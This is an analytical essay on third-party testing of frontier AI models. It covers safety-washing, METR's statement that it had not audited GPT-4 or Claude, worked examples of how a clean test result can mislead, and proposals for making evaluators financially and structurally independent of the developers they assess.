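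*Beware safety-washing* uses the term "safety-washing" for companies misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority. It describes four harms. People become confused about what matters, they work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, they feel safe and prepare less, and the company has less reason to make its product safer because it already has the public's approval. The last harm should worry evaluators most, since it could cancel out the good their tests do.

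### Tests that measure the wrong thing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word for a different fault, presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They worried that developers could do this because many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) do not separate the two.

To find out, they combined the scores of 26 chat models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 70% of the variation among the models. They then checked how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark followed the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly. For MT-Bench, a popular test of how well a model does what people want, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average of about 0.68 between one capability benchmark and another. Around half of the safety benchmarks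 were closely tied to capability or to the amount of computing power used in training.

On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and scored much worse on a benchmark that penalises knowledge useful for making biological weapons. So a developer could release a larger, more dangerous model while reporting a better "safety" score on MT-Bench.

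An evaluator can contribute to this even when everyone describes its work accurately. If it runs a benchmark that mostly measures ability, an accurate report of the score will still mislead people who take it for a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues also note that people tend to label research as safety work when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. A respected evaluator's name could likewise lead people to treat a weak test as safety work, so the evaluator has a reason to check what a benchmark measures before agreeing to run it.

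### How an honest test can mislead

Safety-washing through outside testing usually takes four steps:

1. An evaluator runs a narrow test. It might have two weeks, an early version of the model and time to try one kind of attack.
2. The developer mentions the test in its system card. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out details of the method, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.
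3. Readers infer more than the test supports. A hospital's purchasing manager reads that outside experts tested the model for cyber risks and concludes that it is safe to connect to patients' records.
4. People stop asking for stronger checks. The hospital skips its own tests, and a legislator who was thinking of making outside testing compulsory hears that developers already do it.

Nobody in this sequence has to lie. The evaluator controls the first step, has some influence over the second if it negotiates well, and has little influence over the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe the same difficulty in financial auditing as an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors see their task as more modest.

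The gap is likely to be wide in AI. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Because a change to the model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, they want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions fail. A sentence in a system card doesn't lapse, and customers may keep relying on it for as long as the model is on sale.

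### METR's statement that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude

METR had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people had become unsure whether it was an auditor. In 2024, it said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR gave several reasons. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, that is, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. They also did not see the version that OpenAI released, which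 could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

OpenAI had disclosed these last two limits in GPT-4's system card and added that the testers would need to do more experiments before anyone could judge the risk reliably. People were still confused, though METR didn't say how many or who they were, so this is weak evidence about readers in general. But it suggests that an evaluator cannot prevent misunderstanding just by getting its caveats into the system card, because many people will hear about the test without reading the card.

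In the statement, METR described the tests as research collaborations, or as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, and said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation. It did not call the tests a mistake. The pilots seem to have led to real auditing, since METR's later review of Anthropic's sabotage report did count as an audit. METR could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing its clarification alongside the first system card instead of waiting until 2024.

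### Does outside testing change whom people trust?

There is little direct evidence on whether outside testing of a frontier model makes people trust it more. In the closest experiments, ordinary people saw certification labels on products, most of which were imaginary.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, invented a label for "trustworthy AI" and tested it in three experiments. In the largest, 846 people, recruited to be representative of the UK population, read about imaginary AI systems. Some of these systems did something important, such as screening job applications, and others did something trivial, such as recommending music. For some people, one system carried the label and a note explaining that a panel of experts had checked it. On a seven-point scale, the label raised people's trust in the system's competence by about 0.8 points and their intention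 to use it by somewhat more than half a point. The effect was about the same for important and trivial uses. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, so developers may come under pressure to get a label of some kind, however little it means.

An earlier experiment in the series, with 232 people, compared a plain label with one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust more, although the system was the same. Evaluators should be wary of this result because extra detail can impress people as well as inform them, and the longer label added principles but no statement of limits.

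An evaluator's effect would probably be smaller than these. The participants had little information besides the label, and in the largest experiment the researchers told people outright when a system had no label, which few developers would do. Other researchers have found weaker effects or none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites studies from 2008 and 2024 in which labels did not change trust, and a 2020 suggestion that labels help only when people do not already find a system trustworthy enough. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged particular situations, but it made the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent.

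People may also correct their first impressions. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people in an online study used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people who were told it had a certificate rated their trust at 3.53, against 3.19 for the others, and were slightly less vigilant. After they used it, its performance mattered much more than the certificate, and certified systems that worked badly disappointed people more. This is reassuring about faults users can see, but much less so about the hospital's model, which might work perfectly every day until an attacker found the weakness.

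Research on elections somewhat supports the idea that people respond more to the existence of a check than to its result. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about post-election audits. Unless an audit uncovered exceptionally large errors, its findings mattered much less to people's confidence than how officials conducted it. Voters are used to elections, but most people have never heard of an AI evaluation, so the finding may not carry over.

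None of these experiments measured the reactions of regulators or of investors in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would help developers win contracts from governments and regulated industries, and would help insurers price AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise expects outside evaluation to support buying decisions and increase public trust. These predictions are sensible, but they are not measurements. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some interest in the predictions being right. Evaluators should assume that their involvement will raise trust by an amount they cannot estimate well.

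### What a clean result is worth

A simple calculation shows how far readers can go wrong even if they understand that no test is perfect. Suppose that 20% of the models submitted for testing are unacceptable, in the sense that an informed and impartial judge would not release them. A short test flags 30% of the unacceptable models and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

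| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 models with a clean result, 140 are unacceptable. A model that passes therefore has about a 16% chance of being unacceptable, only slightly below the 20% chance it had before the evaluation.

Now suppose customers assume the test catches 90% of unacceptable models. They would expect it to flag 180 of the 200 and miss 20. With the same 760 acceptable models passing, they would put the risk at 20 in 780, or under 3%, when the true risk is about six times that.

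In general, if *p* is the share of models that are unacceptable, *d* is the chance that the test flags an unacceptable model, and *f* is the chance that it flags an acceptable one, then

risk after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The customers in this example use the right formula but the wrong value of *d*. An evaluator could help them by publishing its best estimate of *d*, which it might get by running the test on models with deliberately planted weaknesses. If it has no idea what *d* is, it should say so, because otherwise readers will assume their own value.

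The error matters when it changes a decision. A hospital that accepts a risk of up to 5% would refuse an untested model at 20%, and would also refuse this one if it knew that the risk was still 16% after the clean result. It buys the model only because it misunderstands that result and believes the risk is under 3%.

The same test is much more useful when it flags something. Of the 100 flagged models, 60 are unacceptable, so a flag raises the probability that a model is unacceptable from 20% to 60%. A developer that sees one should investigate before going further. It can therefore be reasonable for an evaluator to run a weak test for the developer's benefit but refuse to let anyone cite a clean result as evidence of safety.

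Developers often state in a system card that outsiders tested the model but give no results. If a developer would include that statement whatever the testers found, readers learn nothing from it about whether the model passed. They should leave their estimate at 20% unless they have reason to think the developer fixed what the testers found.

### When added trust outweighs a safer model

An evaluator may reduce the chance of a harmful release and still do harm overall, if its involvement leads more people to rely on the model. Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of releasing a harmful model without outside testing, and an 8% chance with it. Suppose also that news of the testing raises exposure by 30%, either because more people use the model or because they use it for riskier things. If harm grows in proportion to exposure, then expected harm is the chance of a harmful release multiplied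 by exposure. Setting exposure without testing at 100 gives these figures:

| What happens | Chance of a harmful release | Exposure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside tests the model | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |
| The evaluator tests it and trust rises | 8% | 130 | 10.4 |
| The evaluator tests it and publicises the limits of the test | 8% | 110 | 8.8 |
| A less careful evaluator tests it instead | 9.5% | 130 | 12.35 |

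In the second row, expected harm is 4% higher than if nobody had tested the model, even though the model is less likely to be harmful. Expected harm would be unchanged if exposure rose by 25%, because 0.08 × 125 = 10. More generally, if testing cuts the chance of a harmful release by a fraction *r*, taking part reduces expected harm only if exposure rises by less than *r*/(1 − *r*).

The last two rows suggest what the evaluator can do about this. If the evaluator makes the limits of its work well known and so holds the rise in exposure to 10%, expected harm falls by 12%. If a less careful organisation would otherwise have taken its place, the results should be compared with 12.35, not 10, so even the second row is an improvement. This is the replacement defence again, subject to the same conditions.

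The calculation leaves out the benefits of wider use. If most models are harmless and helpful, 30% more use of them is mostly good, and an evaluator that counts only harm will turn down too many evaluations. The calculation also assumes that harm depends on how many people trust the model. This is much less true of a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon than of a hospital that comes to depend on the model, because the terrorist only needs access and the victims may never have heard of the model. So added trust is a weaker reason to refuse to test whether a model can help build mass-casualty weapons than to refuse to test whether it is reliable enough for medicine or banking.

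### The case for taking part

The best argument for taking part is that evaluators find faults and developers fix them, as happened with the British and American government institutes. Developers' own staff could find some of these faults, but they work under pressures that outsiders mostly escape. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. They also mention groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider who doesn't know the staff may find it easier to say that the tests are inadequate.

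Some of the benefit may come before the tests begin. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research from 2005 which found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. If the same is true of AI developers, a company may strengthen its safeguards before an outside evaluation. An evaluator that judged its usefulness only by the faults it found would miss this benefit. A company's board can also learn from a review whether staff are following the company's safety framework, with less risk to company secrets than publishing the details.

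Taking part can also produce evidence for people outside the company. Otherwise, they have only the developer's account and what they can learn by using the finished product, and using it reveals little about systems that the developer runs only internally. Evaluators that work with several developers can compare them, notice weaknesses that several models share, and pass on good safeguards from one company to another.

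Finally, taking part gives evaluators the practice they need. When METR tested GPT-4, nobody had much experience of looking for dangerous abilities in such a model, and the only way to gain it was to take part. Regulation also depends on this practice, because a legislature can hardly require competent audits if no one knows how to do them. The Singapore Consensus reports broad academic agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure facilities can make such access possible. It also reports that the facilities companies use fall short of what is possible. Evaluators that take part are in a good position to ask developers to close that gap.

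### The case against

Critics can accept all of this and still think that evaluators should stay away. On their view, voluntary testing lets developers gain the appearance of oversight on their own terms. The developer chooses the evaluator, has a large say in the timing and scope of the work, controls what the evaluator may publish and then decides whether to release. Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. When METR worked on similar terms, it refused to describe the result as meaningful oversight. Critics may fairly ask why evaluators let the public think their work is oversight when they won't call it that themselves.

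An evaluator can do honest, competent and useful work and still leave the public less safe if that work helps to delay a good law making testing compulsory. Whenever an evaluator finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the developer can cite the fix to lawmakers as evidence that voluntary testing works. The fix improves one model, but a two-year delay in the law would affect every model that any company releases in that time.

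Evaluators may also become less demanding. Developers are likely to invite those that are pleasant to work with more often than those that embarrass them, and the evaluators invited more often will gain experience, staff and reputation. After some years, the leading evaluators could be the ones that developers found easiest to deal with. This could happen without anyone planning it or acting corruptly, and those evaluators would sincerely believe they had succeeded on merit.

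Taking part also occupies people who could do something else. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* complained that people worried about AI and human extinction had been "far too placated" by the safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and should try other things, such as pushing for a moratorium. The complaint was about internal teams, but it applies equally well to external evaluators. Few people know enough to explain to a parliament why a model is dangerous, and a good number of them spend their time running short tests under confidentiality agreements.

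When something goes wrong, outside testing may help the developer escape blame. Brundage and colleagues consider it an advantage that companies could use audits in court, and that businesses adopting AI could use them to show that they took reasonable care. A patient injured when a hospital's computers failed might disagree, because the developer and the hospital could both cite the outside experts, and the experts could reply that they had no power to stop the release.

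*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) partly supports the critics. It surveys audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, finds that their designs vary widely, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. But it recommends better design of the institutions around audits, which supports reforming outside testing more than abandoning it.

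Much of the critics' case depends on what would happen if evaluators refused to take part. If refusal would bring compulsory testing sooner, it might be justified even though some faults would go unfixed. Events so far give only limited support to the idea that it would. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all adopted rules while developers were inviting evaluators in, and Illinois even required annual audits, so voluntary testing has not prevented legislation. The critics can reply that none of these laws lets an evaluator stop a release, as they would expect if voluntary testing had weakened the demand for stronger laws. This is hard to settle without knowing what laws would have passed if evaluators had refused.

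The critics' argument seems stronger for evaluators as a group than for any single evaluator. Lawmakers probably won't notice if one evaluator refuses, and the developer may hire someone worse. But if most of this very small field refused to work on bad terms, developers would have to offer better ones or admit that they had no outside testers. The critics' argument is therefore a good reason for evaluators to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose creation Brundage and colleagues welcome, would be an obvious place to do so.

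### When an evaluator should decline

METR's reasons for not calling its work an audit are a useful starting point, but they would be too strict as grounds for refusal, since they would have ruled out the pilots from which METR learned its trade. An evaluator can accept poor access and a confidentiality agreement if everyone understands that it is doing research. It should decline if any of the following is true and the developer will not change it:

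- **People will think the test ruled out a danger that it could not have found.** A two-week test with an ordinary user's access cannot show that a determined attacker would fail. If the developer wants to mention such a test without saying this in the same place, the evaluator is lending its name to a false impression.
- **The results cannot affect anything.** This is so if the developer will have released the model before the evaluator reports, and nobody outside the company will see the findings. If users will see them, a late report may still be worth writing.
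- **The developer will release a different model from the one tested and will not say so.** Small changes are normal. A change that makes the model noticeably more capable, or removes a safeguard, makes the old result worthless.
- **The evaluator may not correct a misleading account of its own work.** This is worse where the company also has a right of silent exit, because the public may then hear only about the tests that went well.
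- **The evaluator cannot afford to deliver bad news.** If losing this developer would mean closing down, its staff will find reasons to soften the report, and they may not notice that they are doing it.
- **The evaluator expects the added trust to do more harm than the tests prevent.** It should make this estimate before it signs anything, and should be honest about who would replace it and how much worse they would be.

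An evaluator that fears safety-washing but thinks the tests are worth running can offer to run them privately if the developer agrees not to use the evaluator's name or the results in publicity. The developer still learns about any faults the tests find, and customers have much less to misinterpret. New York's disclosure rule will make this arrangement harder from January 2027, so the evaluator should agree with the developer in advance on how the summary required by the rule will describe its work.

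A developer might collect a few refusals from evaluators and present them as proof that no qualified evaluator was available, which could excuse it from outside testing under the European Union's code of practice. An evaluator that declines because of the terms should therefore put its reasons in writing, say that it was qualified and willing, and list the changes that would have led it to accept.

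## Making an evaluator independent: who pays, appoints and oversees it

An evaluator can decline one developer's terms, but it will face most of the same pressures at the next company. Developers control the models it needs to study, somebody has to pay its staff, and many of the people who can do the work have friends or former colleagues at the companies they test. Structural independence means having funding, appointment, ownership and oversight arrangements that stop the evaluated company from influencing the result, and private evaluators of frontier models have only some of these.

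### How an honest evaluator becomes biased

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption is a lesser problem among auditors than bias they don't notice. Its theory of "moral seduction" holds that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An auditor who wants the client to be in the clear examines favourable evidence less closely. After letting a doubtful practice pass one year, the auditor finds it awkward to object the next. Each step seems reasonable, so the auditor can sincerely deny being biased. The article draws on psychology and the history of American accounting, and does not measure how biased auditors are. But the theory should apply to AI evaluators, because their work involves many judgement calls.

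An evaluator may have to decide whether three successful attacks in 200 attempts are a pattern or a fluke, whether an attack that needed a hint should count, and whether a weakness belongs in the summary or the appendix. Suppose a report involves ten borderline decisions, and an impartial evaluator would settle each in the developer's favour half the time. The chance that eight or more go the developer's way is about 5%. If the hope of future work raises the chance for each decision from 50% to 60%, the chance of eight or more rises to about 17%, although anyone who checked a single decision would find it defensible.

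Repeat business is the most familiar source of this bias. The best-known case comes from financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen failed to challenge Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small, so they can depend heavily on a single developer's contracts.

Future access can have the same effect on an evaluator that takes no money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the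 companies. METR stands by its findings. Each of these decisions may have been right, but they all favoured the developers.

Evaluators' staff can have a personal stake in the developers they assess. Someone who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, and may be unable to sell them quickly if the company is private. Others may hope to work for a developer in the future. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how people move between developers, evaluators and the charities that fund them. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and had directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

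Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An evaluator with such ties may find it easy to criticise a company in general but hard to write that a friend's safety test was careless.

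These ties can also work against the developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much work on AI risk. An evaluator whose donors and friends think AI could destroy humanity might be too quick to see danger. Developers might therefore be right to call some reports alarmist, even if the public is right that others are too soft.

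### Who pays evaluators now

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Besides donations, it has a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. But developers give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which it uses for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew that access, METR would have to pay for it or do less work.

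Free access from an AI provider gives an evaluator less independence than a grant of the same value. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but credits from an AI provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design of an evaluation but not the resources it needed were never more than partially independent.

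OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either with money, with help covering the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. That rule is necessary but weak, because the evaluator still knows who will award the next contract.

Apollo Research generally asks to be paid at market rates. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It removes people from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest, and turns down work that would misrepresent its results.

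It isn't obvious whether METR or Apollo has the better arrangement. METR can lose a developer's cooperation without losing its income, but it depends on donors, who may lose interest or have strong views about AI. Apollo relies less on donors and more on customers. If every evaluator copied METR, the field's growth would be limited by philanthropic funding, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable to support the field.

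Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, which should produce much better evidence but also means that the evaluators will spend their days with the people whose work they judge.

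### METR's conflict policy and the AEF-1 standard

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In the disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR reveals ties it could have kept quiet, but does not say which staff have friends at which company or whether those staff worked on the report. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties, for example an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client.

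The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that METR helped to found, has tried to set a common minimum standard, AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 covers whether an evaluator had enough access, resources and freedom of analysis, and was open about its methods. Brundage and colleagues add that it forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

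Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks AEF-1's rules are far too loose. He imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and its rules are lenient about family and friends. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

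The Forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosures. For example, it could require staff to declare any job, consulting work or offer from the past two years, and large donors to declare their holdings. Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators, is more serious. No disclosure rule could fix that, because nearly every evaluator would have to disclose the same thing.

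### Disclosure, equity bans and cooling-off periods

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the pressure it puts on an evaluator. Disclosure works best when readers can respond, for instance by choosing a different evaluator or asking for a second opinion. A hospital's purchasing manager who reads that an evaluator gets a quarter of its income from a developer can do neither, and doesn't know how much to discount the report.

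Banning auditors from owning shares in the company they audit removes a direct financial stake. Brundage and colleagues would apply the ban to lead auditors but let other team members keep such shares if they declare them, because so many experts own some that a total ban might leave too few auditors. The ban does not cover shares in a competitor, which give an auditor a reason to be too harsh. Index funds are also an awkward case, because an auditor may own a little of many AI companies through them without having chosen any.

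A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator. It makes an immediate job offer less tempting, though someone who hopes to join the developer in three years will still want the developer to like them. It also delays evaluators from hiring former employees of developers, who in a small field are often the people who know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit.

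Auditors in other fields also limit how much they earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An evaluator paid equally by every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and at least 11 to stay below 10%. Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator would struggle to meet either limit without a good deal of other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

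### Four levels of assurance

How independent an auditor has to be depends partly on how much confidence people want in the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore require more independence with each step up their four levels of assurance. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could say | What the auditor could miss | Independence required |
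|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | "Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" | Problems in systems nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, several sources of income, published terms |
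| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | "We can see every major training run, and none is hidden" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Payment by someone other than the developer; an overseer who can inspect the audit |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | "The hardware records confirm compliance, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

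They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

In the table, outside payment becomes compulsory only at the third level, so the developer may pay for every audit that is currently feasible. This is odd, because an auditor at the first level has to take much of what the company says on trust, and must be willing to offend a client to say that its word is not enough. A biased auditor could do a lot of damage at that level.

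Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for clients may become rubber stamps, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying them. They list payment by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy, but decline to recommend any of these because there is too little evidence about how well they work. This leaves the developer paying by default.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

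Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the regulator, but each plant chose its auditor and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) spent two years testing an alternative with the regulator, and describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the existing system. For the other group:

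1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, and the false readings tended to fall just under the limit. Even if every plant the auditors reported was really over the limit, 52 of every 93 plants that passed (56%) were over it too. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence of compliance, since at best it lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59% to 56%.

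Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also appeared when researchers compared the same firms' audits in the two groups, so the firms had evidently been able to measure pollution properly all along. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants differed), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

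The experiment shows that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report and how the companies they audit behave. It is less clear which change matters most, because the researchers made several at once. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund might achieve little if nobody checked their work.

Checking an evaluator's work is also harder in AI. A second team can repeat a pollution reading at the same chimney and compare it with the legal limit. But two competent teams might test the same AI model for a week and find different weaknesses, and there is no legal limit on how many weaknesses a model can have. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas an AI regulator might find only two organisations able to do a particular test. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit. Plants might not have cut their pollution if the auditors' reports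 had gone to someone who could only give advice.

Even so, evaluators could copy the repeat readings now. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without the first team knowing which tests. If the cost rose in proportion, this would add between $60,000 and $120,000 to an audit at the first assurance level. An evaluator that expected someone to repeat its work would have good reason to decide borderline cases more carefully.

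### Payment by insurers, regulators or a pooled fund

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how risky the developer is, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate report. When the insurer pays, the developer no longer controls the evaluator's fee, but the insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million and a catastrophe causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the cost. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most useful for the everyday risks of using AI systems and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

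A regulator could also hire evaluators and send the developer the bill. The developer would then have no say over the next contract, but its lobbyists might still persuade politicians to cut the regulator's budget. The developer would also still control access to its models, unless the law required it to cooperate.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund financed by the leading AI companies and run by an independent nonprofit. The fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate them after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on 2025 figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company.

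Spending has grown since. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta gave investors forecasts of their capital spending with their annual results in early 2026. At the same rate, these companies alone would contribute about a quarter of a billion dollars:

| Company | Forecast for 2026 | 0.05% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | $100 million |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $87.5–92.5 million |
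| Meta | $115–135 billion | $57.5–67.5 million |
| Total | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million |

These sums are upper limits, because the forecasts include things such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, if a continuous audit costs $5 million a year, $245 million would pay for 49 audits, far more than the number of frontier developers. A tenth of the proposed rate would still pay for almost five. The supply of competent people would limit the field long before funding did.

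A levy on capital spending would also charge Anthropic and OpenAI much less than their share of the risk, because they rent much of their computing power from other companies. Including what developers spend on renting computers in the formula would fix this.

A pooled fund would stop any one company from rewarding or punishing an evaluator through its fees, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should set up the fund. Unless the law prevented it, a company that disliked its evaluators could threaten to stop contributing. Developers would also still control access, so Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

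### Who oversees the evaluators

Accreditation tests whether evaluators are competent and know the professional rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with extra certificates in fields such as biosecurity. This would stop a developer from hiring an unqualified evaluator who would go easy on it, but qualified evaluators would still have a reason to please developers if they wanted more work. If the leading evaluators designed the qualification, it might also keep out newcomers who would have been harder on developers.

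An overseer with the power to inspect evaluators' work is more promising. Brundage and colleagues model their proposed overseer on the board that Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. The overseer could have a second team repeat an audit, fine an evaluator in serious cases, or withdraw its accreditation. Evaluators would then risk a penalty if they tried to please a developer. To make the overseer harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues would draw much of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries, fund it from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. The overseer could still do little about a developer that refused to invite strict evaluators back.

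Under another proposal, a government would set the level of risk that developers must stay below, and private organisations would work out how to stay below it and check that developers did. If the government licensed these verifiers and required every developer to use one, no developer could avoid scrutiny by refusing to take part. But developers would probably look for the most lenient verifier, and verifiers would compete to be lenient, unless the government was willing to withdraw licences. Brundage and colleagues also warn against rewarding developers with broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

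Government evaluators avoid most of the financial pressures. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it does not need developers' fees. Its staff may still want better-paid jobs at developers, and its ministers may want those developers to invest in Britain. Where testing is voluntary, a government also depends on developers for access. A government institute does not necessarily control the tests it takes part in. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore and Britain led the testing. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and prepared test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models.

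Of these reforms, the best supported seems to be a combination of central payment, assignment of evaluators by someone other than the developer, and repeat checks, because roughly this combination worked in Gujarat. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access. Without one, a developer that no longer controlled their pay could still influence them by deciding who saw its next model.

### Does independence reduce an evaluator's blame?

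Even if all these reforms succeeded, the developer might still decide whether to release. Gyges complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and the same might be true of a perfectly independent evaluator.

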